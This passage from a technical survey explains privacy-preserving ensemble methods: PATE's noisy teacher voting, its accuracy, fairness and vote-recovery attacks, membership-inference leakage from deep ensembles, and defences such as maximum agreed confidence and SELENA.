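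These lower totals depend on the private votes, so publishing them leaks a little information too. The 2016 experiments ignored this.

### Gaussian noise and answering only when teachers agree

In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often. Laplace noise of scale 20, which has a standard deviation of about 28, reverses a lead of 130 votes 0.32% of the time, compared with 0.06% for Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. The choice of noise makes little difference when the lead is only 10 votes.

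The difference between Laplace and Gaussian noise grows with the number of classes, because each losing class has its own chance of receiving enough noise to overtake the winner. If the winner leads each of 149 other classes by 130 votes, adding up these chances shows that the risk of a wrong winner is at most about 48% with Laplace noise and 9% with Gaussian noise.

However, noise distributions with the same standard deviation can provide different levels of privacy. In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) compared noise shapes at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, using a family of distributions with density proportional to $e^{-|x|^\beta/\sigma}$, where $\beta=1$ is Laplace and $\beta=2$ is Gaussian. They applied 20 shapes to the votes of 250 teachers on two ten-class image datasets. Label accuracy was almost the same for every $\beta$ from 1 to 2.5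 and slightly lower above 2.5.

In 2018, Papernot and colleagues found a consistent advantage for Gaussian noise on a task with 150 classes, using accounting in which agreement between teachers lowers the measured privacy loss. Rinberg and colleagues' accounting depends only on the noise. The choice of noise therefore seems to matter mainly when there are many classes or the accounting uses the votes. On ten-class tasks, most of the improvement between the two versions of PATE probably comes from Papernot and colleagues' other change, leaving some inputs unlabelled.

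In that version, the owner first adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ to the highest vote count and compares the result with a threshold $T$. If the result is below $T$, the student gets no label for that input. Otherwise, the owner adds fresh Gaussian noise with a smaller standard deviation $\sigma_2$ to every count and releases the label with the highest noisy count. The threshold check adds to the privacy loss for every input, which is why $\sigma_1$ is large. The second step adds to it only when the owner releases a label.

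With so much noise, the check is imprecise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the settings were $T=200$, $\sigma_1=150$ and $\sigma_2=40$ for 250 teachers. A unanimous vote passes the check 63% of the time, and a winner with only 130 votes passes 32% of the time. In another variant, the owner compares the votes with the student's current predictions and uses most of the privacy budget on inputs where the two disagree.

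### How accurate the students are

The table gives the results that Papernot and colleagues reported in 2018, including those from the first version. SVHN consists of house numbers in street photographs. Adult is a set of census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Glyph has 150 printed symbols in many computer fonts. Glyph had 5,000 teachers, and each of the other datasets had 250. $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$ for MNIST and Adult, $10^{-6}$ for SVHN and $10^{-8}$ for Glyph. The bound on TPR at 0.1% FPR is $e^{\varepsilon}\times0.1\%$. The last column is the accuracy of a model trained on all the private data without protection.

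| Task | Noise and voting rule | Labels | $\varepsilon$ | Bound on TPR at 0.1% FPR | Student | Non-private model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 0.77% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.03 | none | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Gaussian, with threshold | 286 | 1.97 | 0.72% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 500 | 5.04 | 15% | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | none | 90.7% | 92.8% |
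| SVHN | Gaussian, with threshold | 3,098 | 4.96 | 14% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | Laplace | 500 | 2.66 | 1.4% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Gaussian, with threshold | 524 | 1.90 | 0.67% | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 7.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Gaussian, with threshold | 10,762 | 2.03 | 0.76% | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Gaussian, compared with student | 4,341 | 0.837 | 0.23% | 73.2% | 82.2% |

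No student was more accurate than the non-private model trained on the same private data. The best students came within 0.7 percentage points on MNIST, 1.2 on SVHN, 1.3 on Adult and 6.7 on Glyph. Small differences between the MNIST students mean little, because the 2016 experiments used only 1,000 test images, giving a standard error of about 0.4 points.

The students do well against weaker baselines. In the 2016 experiments on MNIST, individual teachers averaged 83.9% accuracy, the noisy vote of all 250 teachers reached 93.2%, and the student reached 98.0%. On SVHN, the corresponding figures were 83.2%, 87.8% and 90.7%.

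The values of $\varepsilon$ in the table are not yet safe to publish because they depend on the private data. The 2018 version of PATE adds noise to the privacy total in proportion to how much the private data can affect it. This raises $\varepsilon$ from about 2.0 to 2.5 on MNIST, give or take 0.4 because of the noise, and from 0.84 to 1.0 for the last Glyph student.

### Where the accuracy goes

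Each teacher in the MNIST experiment had only 200 images, which is why a single teacher was much less accurate than the non-private model. Voting recovers most of the lost accuracy. Using more teachers gives the winning label a larger lead in votes, which allows more noise, but eventually each teacher has too few records to learn the task.

PATE needs a lot of private data. In *Individualized PATE*, Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues (2022) ran it on SVHN with 63,257 private images, fewer than in the original experiment, and with a stricter privacy limit of $\varepsilon=1$. The teachers produced only about 90 labels, of which roughly 64% were correct.

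**The labels are few and noisy.** On SVHN, doubling the number of labels from 500 to 1,000 raised the student's accuracy from 82.7% to 90.7%, but it also raised $\varepsilon$ from 5.04 to 8.19. On Glyph, the student reached 75.5% with 10,762 labels, and a model trained on 200,000 answers reached only 77%, compared with 82.2% for the non-private model. Most of the loss on Glyph therefore probably comes from the quality of the teachers' labels rather than their number.

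Noise and selection together can improve the labels, though. Papernot and colleagues found in some experiments that, for the same number of labels, students trained on private labels almost always did better than students trained on non-private ones. They attribute this to the threshold, which tends to remove inputs on which the teachers disagree and are often wrong. The gain is relative to students trained on unfiltered labels, and no student did better than the non-private model.

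**The student needs public data.** The first MNIST student had 9,000 unlabelled images and received labels for only 100 of them. It learned what digits look like from the rest, which made it more accurate than the votes used to label its training images. The "public" images in these experiments came from held-out parts of the same datasets, so they matched the private data almost perfectly. A hospital may have no public scans that resemble its own so closely. The non-private models trained only on the private data, so the comparison, if anything, favours PATE.

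PATE also loses accuracy on unusual cases, for the same reason that it protects them. An odd image, of the kind that Aerni and colleagues found most exposed, influences only one teacher, and the other 249 can outvote that teacher. The student therefore cannot memorise the image, but it also cannot learn from it how to classify similar images. Papernot and colleagues suspect that this partly explains PATE's difficulty with Glyph, where at least 10% of the images have the wrong label and some classes are five times as common as others. Teachers tend to disagree about outliers, so labelling them uses more of the privacy budget, and the student needs many more queries to see enough examples of rare classes.

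### Different budgets for different people

In ordinary PATE, the person who wants the strongest protection determines $\varepsilon$ for everyone. Mühl and colleagues describe two methods that let people choose different values of $\varepsilon$. The first copies the records of people who accept weaker protection and gives the copies to several teachers. The second groups people by their chosen $\varepsilon$, trains separate teachers for each group, and gives more weight to the votes of teachers whose groups accept weaker protection.

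A record copied to $u$ teachers can change $u$ votes. For the same noise, this multiplies the main term in the privacy accounting by $u^2$. Ideally, the owner chooses the number of copies for each group so that all groups reach their privacy limits after about the same number of labels, because labelling must stop as soon as any one group reaches its limit.

In one test, 34% of the records had a limit of $\varepsilon=1$, 43% had a limit of 2 and 23% had a limit of 3. Ordinary PATE had to use $\varepsilon=1$ for all of them and produced 365 labels on MNIST. The two new methods produced 1,333 and 1,312, with almost the same label accuracy of about 97%. On SVHN, ordinary PATE produced 90 labels and the new methods produced 394 and 409. The new methods also produced more accurate students. The extra labels reduce privacy for the people who agreed to weaker protection, so Mühl and colleagues recommend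 informed consent and suggest that a regulator or an ethics committee set the numerical limits.

### Who loses the most accuracy

Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, studied how much noisy voting increases error for different groups of people. For each group, they compared a student trained on noisy votes with one trained on the same teachers' votes without noise. They call the increase in error the excess risk, and they measure unfairness as the difference between the highest and lowest excess risk among the groups. Comparing the two students separates the effect of the noise from any bias the teachers already had.

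A group loses more accuracy if its members lie close to the boundary between two classes, where teachers disagree. With 150 teachers and Gaussian noise of $\sigma=50$, the noise reverses a unanimous vote between two classes 1.7% of the time and a lead of 10 votes 44% of the time. The student therefore learns from more wrong labels for people in such a group.

The size of the input values matters too. For a logistic regression student, Tran and Fioretto prove that the average distance between the parameters learned with and without noise is at most

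$$\frac{1}{m\lambda}\sum_{x}p_x\lVert x\rVert,$$

where $m$ is the number of public inputs, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters, $p_x$ is the chance that noise changes the label of input $x$, and $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the input as a vector. A wrong label does more damage if it belongs to a person with large recorded values, such as very high debts. Two groups of equal size can therefore suffer unequal losses.

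Their experiments on four tabular datasets and one set of face photographs agreed with this analysis. On credit-card data, using more teachers narrowed the gap between groups and raised accuracy. A stronger penalty on large parameters also narrowed the gap, but could lower accuracy.

One proposed remedy is to train the student on soft labels, which give the noisy share of votes for each class instead of only the winner. A vote of 76 to 74 then becomes a nearly even label, and a little noise cannot turn it into a confident wrong answer. On the credit-card data and the face photographs, soft labels narrowed the gap between groups, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary labels or better.

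Tran and Fioretto give soft labels the same privacy loss as ordinary PATE, which is correct for worst-case accounting. However, the reduction in privacy loss for clear votes relies on releasing only the winner, which hardly ever changes when the lead is large, while the noisy shares released as soft labels change every time. On Glyph, the two students with Gaussian noise had an $\varepsilon$ of 2.03 and 0.837, where standard accounting would have given between 8 and 10. An owner who switches to soft labels would lose this reduction.

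The threshold rule may introduce another kind of unfairness. If it removes inputs on which the teachers disagree, the student trains on fewer examples from groups that are harder for the teachers to classify. Tran and Fioretto raise this possibility but do not test it.

### Repeated queries can reveal the votes

Some owners may skip the student and let users query the noisy vote directly. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) shows that a user can recover the vote counts by submitting the same input many times. The teachers' votes stay the same while the noise changes, so how often each class wins depends on the counts.

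With two classes and Gaussian noise of $\sigma=40$, the trailing class wins about 1% of the time if the lead is 130 votes and 43% of the time if the lead is 10. An attacker who observes the percentage can work back to the lead. For more classes, Wang and colleagues calculate the probability that class $k$ wins as

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi_k(a)\prod_{i\neq k}\Phi_i(a)\,da,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the probability density of class $k$'s noisy count and $\Phi_i$ is the probability that the noisy count of class $i$ is below $a$. Their attack then searches for the vote counts whose winning probabilities best match the observed frequencies.

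They tested the attack on the MNIST and SVHN votes of 250 teachers, with total privacy budgets of 1.97 and 4.96, and recovered counts very close to the true ones. More noise made the attack more successful. With $\sigma=10$, for example, a lead of 130 votes would practically never be reversed, and the attacker would learn only that the lead was large. (Enough noise would eventually make the frequencies too similar to tell apart.)

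The vote counts can reveal information about the person described in the query. Wang and colleagues trained 250 teachers to predict income from the Adult data, with all education information removed. The teachers disagreed more about people with doctorates, who make up about 1% of the dataset. The attack flags a person as having a doctorate if fewer than 75% of the teachers agree. On an equal mix of people with and without doctorates, 75% of those flagged had one, which means the attack flags people with doctorates three times as often as others. At the true rate of 1%, only about 3% of those flagged would have a doctorate, so a flag alone is weak evidence about any individual.

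This attack does not infer membership or break the differential privacy guarantee, which covers the teachers' training records and not the inputs that users submit. It also requires answers to the same input to vary between queries, so it does not work against a published student that gives each input a fixed answer.

### Voting on text

PATE works best when there is one correct answer for the teachers to agree on. In text generation, many words can continue the same sentence well, so the votes split between them. If 500 teachers choose independently among 100 equally good words, each word gets about 5 votes, and noise large enough to protect privacy hides which word got the most.

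Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hot PATE*, solve this by making the teachers share their randomness. For every possible word $j$, the owner draws one random number $u_j$ from an exponential distribution and uses it for all the teachers. Teacher $i$, which gives word $j$ the probability $p^{(i)}_j$, then votes for the word with the largest value of $p^{(i)}_j/u_j$. Each teacher on its own still chooses words with its own probabilities. But teachers with identical probabilities always choose the same word, so in the example all 500 votes would go to one word, and drawing new random numbers would usually give a different one. Each record still affects only one vote, so the same noise gives the same guarantee.

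In one experiment, each of 512 teachers was a copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B with ten private instructions in its prompt, and the task was to write a new instruction. With shared randomness, various first words each won at least half the votes in some draw, while independent voting could pass on only one first word. Partway through another sentence, no word won more than 17% of the votes under independent voting.

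In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues used 10,000 prompts that each contained the same list of 100 numbers and a different private number. They measured the share of votes that went to answers with at least a given number of votes, since a higher threshold allows more noise. With shared randomness, 20% of the votes went to answers with at least 2,000 votes. Independent voting reached the same share only when the threshold fell to 250.

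Using prompts also avoids much of the loss from splitting the data, because each teacher starts with a trained language model and needs only a few private examples. The privacy guarantee covers those examples but not the language model's training data. The experiments measured how much variety the votes could pass on, using the number of teachers supporting an output as a stand-in for privacy. Cohen and colleagues did not train a student on the resulting text, so the effect on a classifier's accuracy is still unknown.

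## Deep ensembles, which raise accuracy and leakage together

PATE protects a record by giving it to a single teacher and adding noise to the vote, whereas a deep ensemble trains every network on every record and returns the exact average of their predictions. Engineers use deep ensembles because they raise accuracy. Some privacy researchers had recommended another kind of ensemble, in which each network trains on only part of the data, as a defence against membership inference. Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021), in *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble*, asked whether ensembling can both improve accuracy and defend against membership inference. On most of their datasets, averaging more networks improved accuracy but made members easier to identify from the ensemble's confidence. Their 2022 revision proposes a way to keep the accuracy without the leakage.

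### Networks and attacks

Rezaei and colleagues used nine public datasets. Three are tables (Adult census records, shopping records and Texas hospital records) and six are image collections, including MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. They trained ten networks for each of fifteen combinations of dataset and network type, and compared ensembles of 1, 2, 5 and 10 networks.

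In the comparison across all fifteen, the attacker already knew 80% of the members and trained a classifier on the ensemble's outputs to recognise the rest. A real attacker would rarely know so much. For the tests of defences, the researchers divided the training images in half. The owner trained on one half, and the attacker trained ten shadow models on the other and attacked using the method of Shokri and colleagues. In a stronger version, which Watson and colleagues proposed in 2021, the attacker also compares the record's score with its scores from ten further shadow models. This calibrated attack allows for records that are easy for any network.

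Two simpler attacks use only the predicted class. In the gap attack, the attacker guesses that a record is a member if the model classifies it correctly, so success depends entirely on the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy). In the sampling attack, the attacker makes 50 randomly altered copies of a record and counts how often the predicted class changes.

### Why averaging helps the attacker

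Suppose that $c$ of the $n$ networks classify a record $x$ correctly and the other $m=n-c$ do not. Rezaei and colleagues write the ensemble's confidence as

$$y_{\text{ens}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{c}y_i^{\text{right}}(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}y_j^{\text{wrong}}(x)\right),$$

where $y_i^{\text{right}}$ and $y_j^{\text{wrong}}$ are the confidences of the networks that are right and wrong about the record. Members and non-members could differ in either kind of confidence or in the count $c$. On CIFAR-10, networks that were right were about equally confident about members and non-members, and networks that were wrong differed only slightly. The count differed much more, because each network had fitted the members and so classified them correctly more often. Right answers come with higher confidence, so a larger $c$ raises the average.

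In an invented example with ten networks and two classes, each network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. If nine networks are right about a member, the average is $(9\times0.9+0.2)/10=0.83$. If six are right about a non-member, it is $(6\times0.9+4\times0.2)/10=0.62$. With only one network, the attacker would usually have seen 0.9 in both cases.

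Now suppose each network labels any member correctly 90% of the time and any non-member correctly 60% of the time, independently of the other networks. The ensemble's label is correct whenever at least five networks are right.

| | One network | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Test accuracy | 60% | 83% |
| Generalisation gap | 30 points | 17 points |
| AUC of the gap attack | 0.65 | 0.58 |
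| AUC of an attack on the confidence | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The ensemble is more accurate and has a smaller generalisation gap, yet the attack on its confidence is far stronger. From a single network, the attacker learns only whether that network was right, which is weak evidence of how often such networks are right. The average of ten shows roughly how many were right. The same problem arises when averaging noisy outputs from models that share their training records. The random starts partly hide the effect of a record, and averaging removes that randomness but leaves the effect in place. Real networks make many of the same mistakes as each other, so leakage increases less than in this example.

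In the experiments on CIFAR-10 with one type of network and CIFAR-100 with two, ensembling often narrowed the generalisation gap and weakened the gap attack while strengthening the confidence attack. An ensemble could therefore pass a test for overfitting, such as Jebreel and colleagues' ten-point limit on the gap between training and test accuracy, and still leak more membership information than any of its networks alone.

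Rezaei's doctoral dissertation, *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2023), which extends the study, compares the confidence distributions of members and non-members for one CIFAR-10 class. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero when the distributions are identical, rose from 0.228 for one network to 0.304 for the average of ten. Even among correctly classified images, where the gap attack is useless, it rose from 0.148 to 0.168.

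To check that the count was responsible, Rezaei and colleagues grouped the records by how many of the ten networks classified them correctly. Within nearly every group, members and non-members had almost the same average confidence, and a large difference appeared only when the groups were pooled. They also followed the networks through training and found that the attack on the ensemble overtook the attack on a single network only as the difference in $c$ between members and non-members widened. This is good evidence but not a controlled test, because they tried and failed to change the count without also changing the confidences.

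The same reasoning suggests that ensembling would raise LiRA's AUC, by an amount that depends on how much of the spread in scores comes from random starts. In the record-level formula that Knolle and colleagues use, the AUC depends on the distance between a record's average scores as a member and as a non-member, relative to the spread of its scores. If the averages are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1 in both cases, the AUC is 0.76. If random starts caused all of the spread, averaging the scores of ten networks would raise the AUC to 0.99. If the choice of other training records caused half of the variance, averaging would not reduce that half, and the AUC would rise only to 0.83.

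### How much the leakage grows

Rezaei and colleagues report the calibrated attack's true-positive rates on AlexNet, an older image network, at false-positive rates labelled 0.001 and 0.1, without a unit. These must be percentages, because random guessing at a false-positive rate of 10% would find 10% of members, and every entry in the 0.1 column is below 8%. The DP-SGD entries in that column are close to 0.1%, which is what guessing achieves at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

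The table gives TPR at 0.1% FPR. Bagging trains each network on a random sample of the records, and partitioning trains each on a different part of the data. L2 regularisation penalises large parameters. MMD+Mixup blends pairs of training images and pushes the outputs for members towards those for other records. MemGuard adds noise to the finished output, and DP-SGD adds it to the gradients.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | CIFAR-100, 1 network | 10 |
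|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78% | 2.42% | 4.88% | 6.56% | 0.54% | 5.10% |
| Bagging | 0.78% | 0.71% | 1.34% | 1.72% | 0.54% | 4.52% |
| Partitioning | 0.78% | 1.65% | 3.51% | 6.77% | 0.54% | 5.84% |
| L2 | 0.55% | 1.50% | 2.15% | 3.10% | 0.43% | 4.47% |
| MMD+Mixup | 1.90% | 3.04% | 3.36% | 3.15% | 2.21% | 6.97% |
| MemGuard | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DP-SGD | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

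Without a defence, the share of CIFAR-10 members that the attacker could identify was more than eight times as high for an ensemble of ten networks as for a single network. If one candidate in ten is a member, the attacker's precision rises from 46% to 88%.

In the 0.001% column, the rate for the undefended CIFAR-10 networks rises from 0.08% to 2.20%. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so a false-positive rate of 0.001% allows no false positives, and the result depends on the single non-member with the highest score. Jebreel and colleagues re-examined LiRA and found that the records an attacker flags at extremely low false-positive rates are poorly reproducible between runs, so the 0.1% column is the better guide. Small differences in that column also mean little, because Rezaei and colleagues did not repeat their measurements with whole ensembles of new networks.

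Bagging reduced the leakage of an ensemble of ten networks by about three quarters on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on CIFAR-100. It also lowers accuracy. An earlier version of *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* reports that, on CIFAR-10, bagging leaked more by attack AUC than a plain deep ensemble of similar accuracy. Each bagged network trains on fewer images and overfits them more. Whether bagging helps therefore depends on the leakage measure and the baseline.

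**Partitioning** the training data among ten networks gave no protection. PATE also trains networks on separate records, but it needs noise as well. Without noise, the attacker sees the exact average, and each network has overfitted its own part of the data. Rezaei describes the parts as non-overlapping, so each of the ten networks should have trained on only 2,500 images and produced quite different outputs from a network trained on all 25,000. Yet the average difference from the undefended ensemble's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.07 with two networks to 0.03 with ten. That would make more sense if each network had skipped one part and trained on the rest, so the result is weak evidence about training on disjoint parts.

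L2 regularisation comes closest to reducing leakage without lowering accuracy. An ensemble of regularised networks was often both more accurate and less exposed than an unregularised ensemble of the same size. This agrees with Jebreel and colleagues' finding that ordinary measures against overfitting can weaken LiRA without reducing accuracy, and it makes a regularised ensemble a fairer baseline than a plain one. Adding more regularised networks still raised accuracy and leakage together.

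MMD+Mixup made a single network leak more. The zeros for MemGuard are weak evidence of safety, because MemGuard masks the confidence scores that this attack relies on.

Stopping training early is another option. An ensemble of AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10 for only five epochs leaked less than a single network trained for 81 epochs, and it was slightly less accurate than that network's roughly 70%. The owner can therefore use ensembling to improve privacy instead of accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues also tried weighting the networks, combining versions of one network from different points in its training, and training the networks jointly to be diverse. Whenever accuracy rose, the attack also became more successful. Averaging the networks' raw scores before converting them to probabilities leaked slightly less than averaging the probabilities.

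### An ensemble of noisy networks

The DP-SGD row is a direct test of noise and ensembling together. Rezaei and colleagues trained the networks with $\varepsilon$ between about 3 and 5 at $\delta=10^{-5}$. Even against an ensemble of ten of these networks, the calibrated attack did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and hardly better on CIFAR-100.

Single networks trained with DP-SGD had poor accuracy, 42% and 60%, presumably at two privacy settings on CIFAR-10. The undefended AlexNet reached about 70%, but the comparison is rough because the owner in the DP-SGD tests had to give half of the training images to the attacker. Rezaei and colleagues count DP-SGD among the methods that failed to improve accuracy and privacy together. They show the ensembles' test accuracy only on a graph, without printed values, so the exact gain from averaging is unavailable.

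One measure suggests that averaging repaired little of the damage from DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, the average difference between the outputs of a DP-SGD ensemble and an undefended ensemble of the same size was 0.49 with one network and 0.46 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.87 to 0.82. If the damage had been random error in each network's output, averaging ten networks should have removed much more of it. More likely, the noise kept every network from learning certain useful features, and averaging cannot restore features that none of the networks learned.

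The formal guarantee also weakens as the ensemble grows, unless the networks share one privacy budget, and Rezaei and colleagues do not say that theirs did. By Kulynych and Honkela's conversion, $\varepsilon=4.4$ at this $\delta$ corresponds to $\mu=1$, which limits an attacker to a TPR of 1.8% at 0.1% FPR. Ten such networks trained on the same records have a combined $\mu$ of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, which raises the limit to 53%. The measured TPR of 0.09% is far below this. Part of the difference is probably real protection, since the limit applies even to an extremely well-informed attacker, and part may be due to the weakness of the calibrated attack.

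### Where ensembling did not increase leakage

On Adult, Texas and MNIST, where the networks seldom disagreed, ensembling changed neither accuracy nor leakage much. If all ten networks are right about a record, or all ten are wrong, averaging their outputs gives no more information than one network would. This fits well with the proposed mechanism, in which the disagreement that lets an ensemble correct mistakes also lets the attacker count the networks that are right.

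The sampling attack usually became weaker as the ensemble grew, and often did worse than the gap attack. Ensembles are more robust than single networks, so small random changes to a picture are less likely to change the predicted class, whether or not the picture was in the training data.

Rezaei and colleagues also ran a label-only attack that searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model predict another class. Its AUC was about the same for single networks and ensembles. But with larger ensembles, the search more often failed to find such a change within its fixed number of steps, and they acknowledge that a longer search might give a different result. These findings show that two label-only attacks did not benefit from ensembling, but they don't show that ensembling protects against all such attacks.

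### Returning one network's confidence

Since averaging reveals the count, Rezaei and colleagues propose to keep the average for choosing the label but to return something else as the confidence. Their main rule, maximum agreed confidence, has three steps:

1. The owner averages the outputs of all the networks and takes the class with the highest average as the ensemble's label.
2. The owner finds the networks whose own prediction is that label.
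3. The owner returns the full output of the most confident of those networks.

The label is always the one that ordinary averaging would give, so accuracy does not change. In the invented example, the user receives a probability of 0.9 for the correct class whether six or nine networks are right. The attacker can no longer tell how many networks are right and learns only whether the ensemble's label is correct. The AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.58, below the single network's 0.65, while test accuracy stays at 83%.

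This is why Rezaei and colleagues say that the rule improves both accuracy and privacy, using a single undefended network as the baseline. Compared with an ordinary deep ensemble, the rule improves only privacy. On CIFAR-10, the calibrated attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR was 0.19% for ten networks with the rule, 0.78% for one network and 6.56% for the ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding rates were 0.13%, 0.54% and 5.10%. The rule requires no new training, so an owner can apply it to an existing ensemble.

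One variant of the main rule returns the output of the first network that agrees with the ensemble's label. It behaves much like a single network and leaked slightly more than the main rule (0.29% on CIFAR-10). A second variant returns the output of the most confident network, even if that network disagrees with the ensemble. This can occasionally change the label and slightly lower accuracy, and it leaked about as much as the main rule (0.18%).

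The main rule can hide disagreement between the networks in a deep ensemble, a drawback that accuracy does not measure. Users often want the ensemble's confidence to show how certain a prediction is. If six networks choose one class and four choose another, an average of 0.62 reflects the disagreement, but the rule replaces it with 0.9. Rezaei and colleagues prefer the rule to MemGuard because the rule's answer comes from a real network and differs less from the average (by 0.06 instead of 0.37 on CIFAR-10). They leave open whether that answer is as useful as a single network's for estimating confidence.

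### Whether the repair would survive a stronger attack

The rule works only while the networks stay secret. Rezaei and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the networks separately can average the outputs and bypass the rule. It therefore does not protect an ensemble that its owner publishes.

The evidence is weaker than the low percentages suggest, even for a service that returns only the final answer. For one CIFAR-10 class, Rezaei measured a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.260 between members and non-members under the rule, which is lower than the 0.304 for ordinary averaging but higher than the 0.228 for a single network. Among correctly classified images alone, the rule's divergence was much lower than the single network's, at 0.085 against 0.148. These figures cover only one class and a different network from the one in the table, so they don't refute the claim, but they suggest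 that the improvement over a single network depends on how the attacker uses the confidence.

The calibrated attack is also fairly weak. It identified 0.78% of members for a single undefended CIFAR-10 network, while Carlini and colleagues identified 8.4% with LiRA at the same false-positive rate, although on a different network. Part of the difference may come from the shadow models. In standard LiRA, half of them train on the record being tested. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) describes an offline form that needs less computation, in which none of them do, so the attacker can test only whether the target's score is unusually high for a non-member. The calibrated attack resembles the offline form because its shadow models never trained on the owner's records. It also appears to have used single networks as shadow models, while an attacker who knew about the rule would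 train whole ensembles and apply the rule to them.

Such an attacker would probably do well on the most exposed records. For example, a picture of a person might carry the wrong label "truck". If the picture is in the training data and nine of ten networks memorise it, the ensemble predicts "truck" and the rule returns perhaps 0.95 for that class. If the picture is not in the data, the ensemble predicts something else and the rule returns a probability close to zero for "truck". The attacker can therefore infer membership from the predicted label alone. Because the rule never changes that label, it cannot hide this kind of memorisation, and any attack that uses only labels works exactly as well as it does against ordinary averaging.

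Rezaei and colleagues did not use canaries, and their figures are averages over a dataset in which most images are much less revealing than canaries. No published study since 2023 appears to have tested the rule with LiRA or with an attack designed for it. The test would be practical. Aerni and colleagues' procedure needs 64 models for each defence, so ensembles of ten would require 640 networks. Training them would take 64 hours at the six minutes per CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues needed.

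## Ensembles that avoid the models trained on a record

An owner who trains each network on only part of the data can answer a query about a record using networks that were not trained on it. This is impossible in a deep ensemble, where every network trains on all the data. SELENA and MIAShield both avoid the networks trained on a record, and neither adds noise. In their designers' tests, they lose far less accuracy than DP-SGD, but a record can still leak through its effect on the answers to other queries, and noise would have helped limit that leak.

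### How SELENA works

Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, built SELENA in two stages. In the first, called Split-AI, the owner trains $K$ models and, for every training record, randomly picks $L$ of them that must not train on it. Their example has three training records, with $K=5$ and $L=2$:

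| Record | Models that train on it | Models that never see it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

If someone queries A, Split-AI returns the average output of models 4 and 5. No model has trained on a new record D, but an average of all five would behave differently from an average of two, and the difference could show that D is a non-member. Split-AI therefore picks a training record at random, say B, and answers the query about D with models 2 and 3, the pair that did not train on B.

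Each model trains on $(K-L)/K$ of the data. Tang and colleagues used $K=25$ and $L=10$, so each model trained on 60% of the records. Each teacher in a PATE ensemble of 250 trains on 0.4%.

Split-AI alone has two weaknesses. It identifies training records by exact match, so if an attacker changes one pixel of A, Split-AI treats it as a new record and may answer using models trained on A. An attacker can also tell A from D by repeating each query. The answer for A never changes because it always comes from the same pair of models, while the answer for D changes whenever Split-AI draws a different training record.

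The second stage removes both weaknesses. The owner runs each training record through Split-AI once and keeps the resulting probabilities as the record's label. The owner then trains a new network, the student, on the same records with these labels. Only the student answers queries, so the owner can delete the other models. Unlike PATE, SELENA needs no public data, but its student trains directly on the private inputs.

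### The proof for a single query

Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who queries Split-AI once about one record learns nothing about whether that record is a member. In their setting, the attacker names $2n$ candidate records and the owner trains on a random $n$ of them. The attacker then sees the output for one candidate, $x$, and guesses whether $x$ is a member.

If $x$ is a member, the output comes from $L$ models that trained on random parts of the other $n-1$ members. If $x$ is a non-member, Split-AI draws a member $x'$ and uses the $L$ models that did not train on $x'$, which trained on random parts of the remaining $n-1$ members. In both cases the $n-1$ records are a random selection from the candidates other than $x$, so the output has the same distribution and the attacker is right half the time, however unusual $x$ is.

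The result for the student is weaker, because the student only imitates Split-AI. Suppose that, for all but a share $\beta$ of the records, the distribution of the student's output differs from that of Split-AI's by at most $\alpha$ (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event). The attacker is then right with probability at most

$$0.5+\alpha+\beta.$$

This is an average over records, so with $\beta=0.01$ and 50,000 records, 500 of them could have no protection. Neither result covers an attacker who queries several records or an altered copy of one.

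### Accuracy and attack success

Tang and colleagues tested SELENA on CIFAR-100 and on two tabular datasets with 100 classes each. Purchase100 holds shopping records, and Texas100 holds hospital records. Their attacker already knew half of the members. Each cell gives test accuracy, followed by the attacker's accuracy at identifying membership on an equal mix of members and non-members. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

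| Model | Purchase100 | Texas100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 83.2% / 67.3% | 52.3% / 66.0% | 77.0% / 74.8% |
| Average of all 25 models | 83.4% / 62.0% | 56.6% / 67.7% | 78.1% / 69.2% |
| Split-AI | 83.0% / 50.3% | 55.9% / 50.7% | 77.7% / 50.8% |
| SELENA's student | 79.3% / 54.3% | 52.6% / 55.1% | 74.6% / 58.3% |
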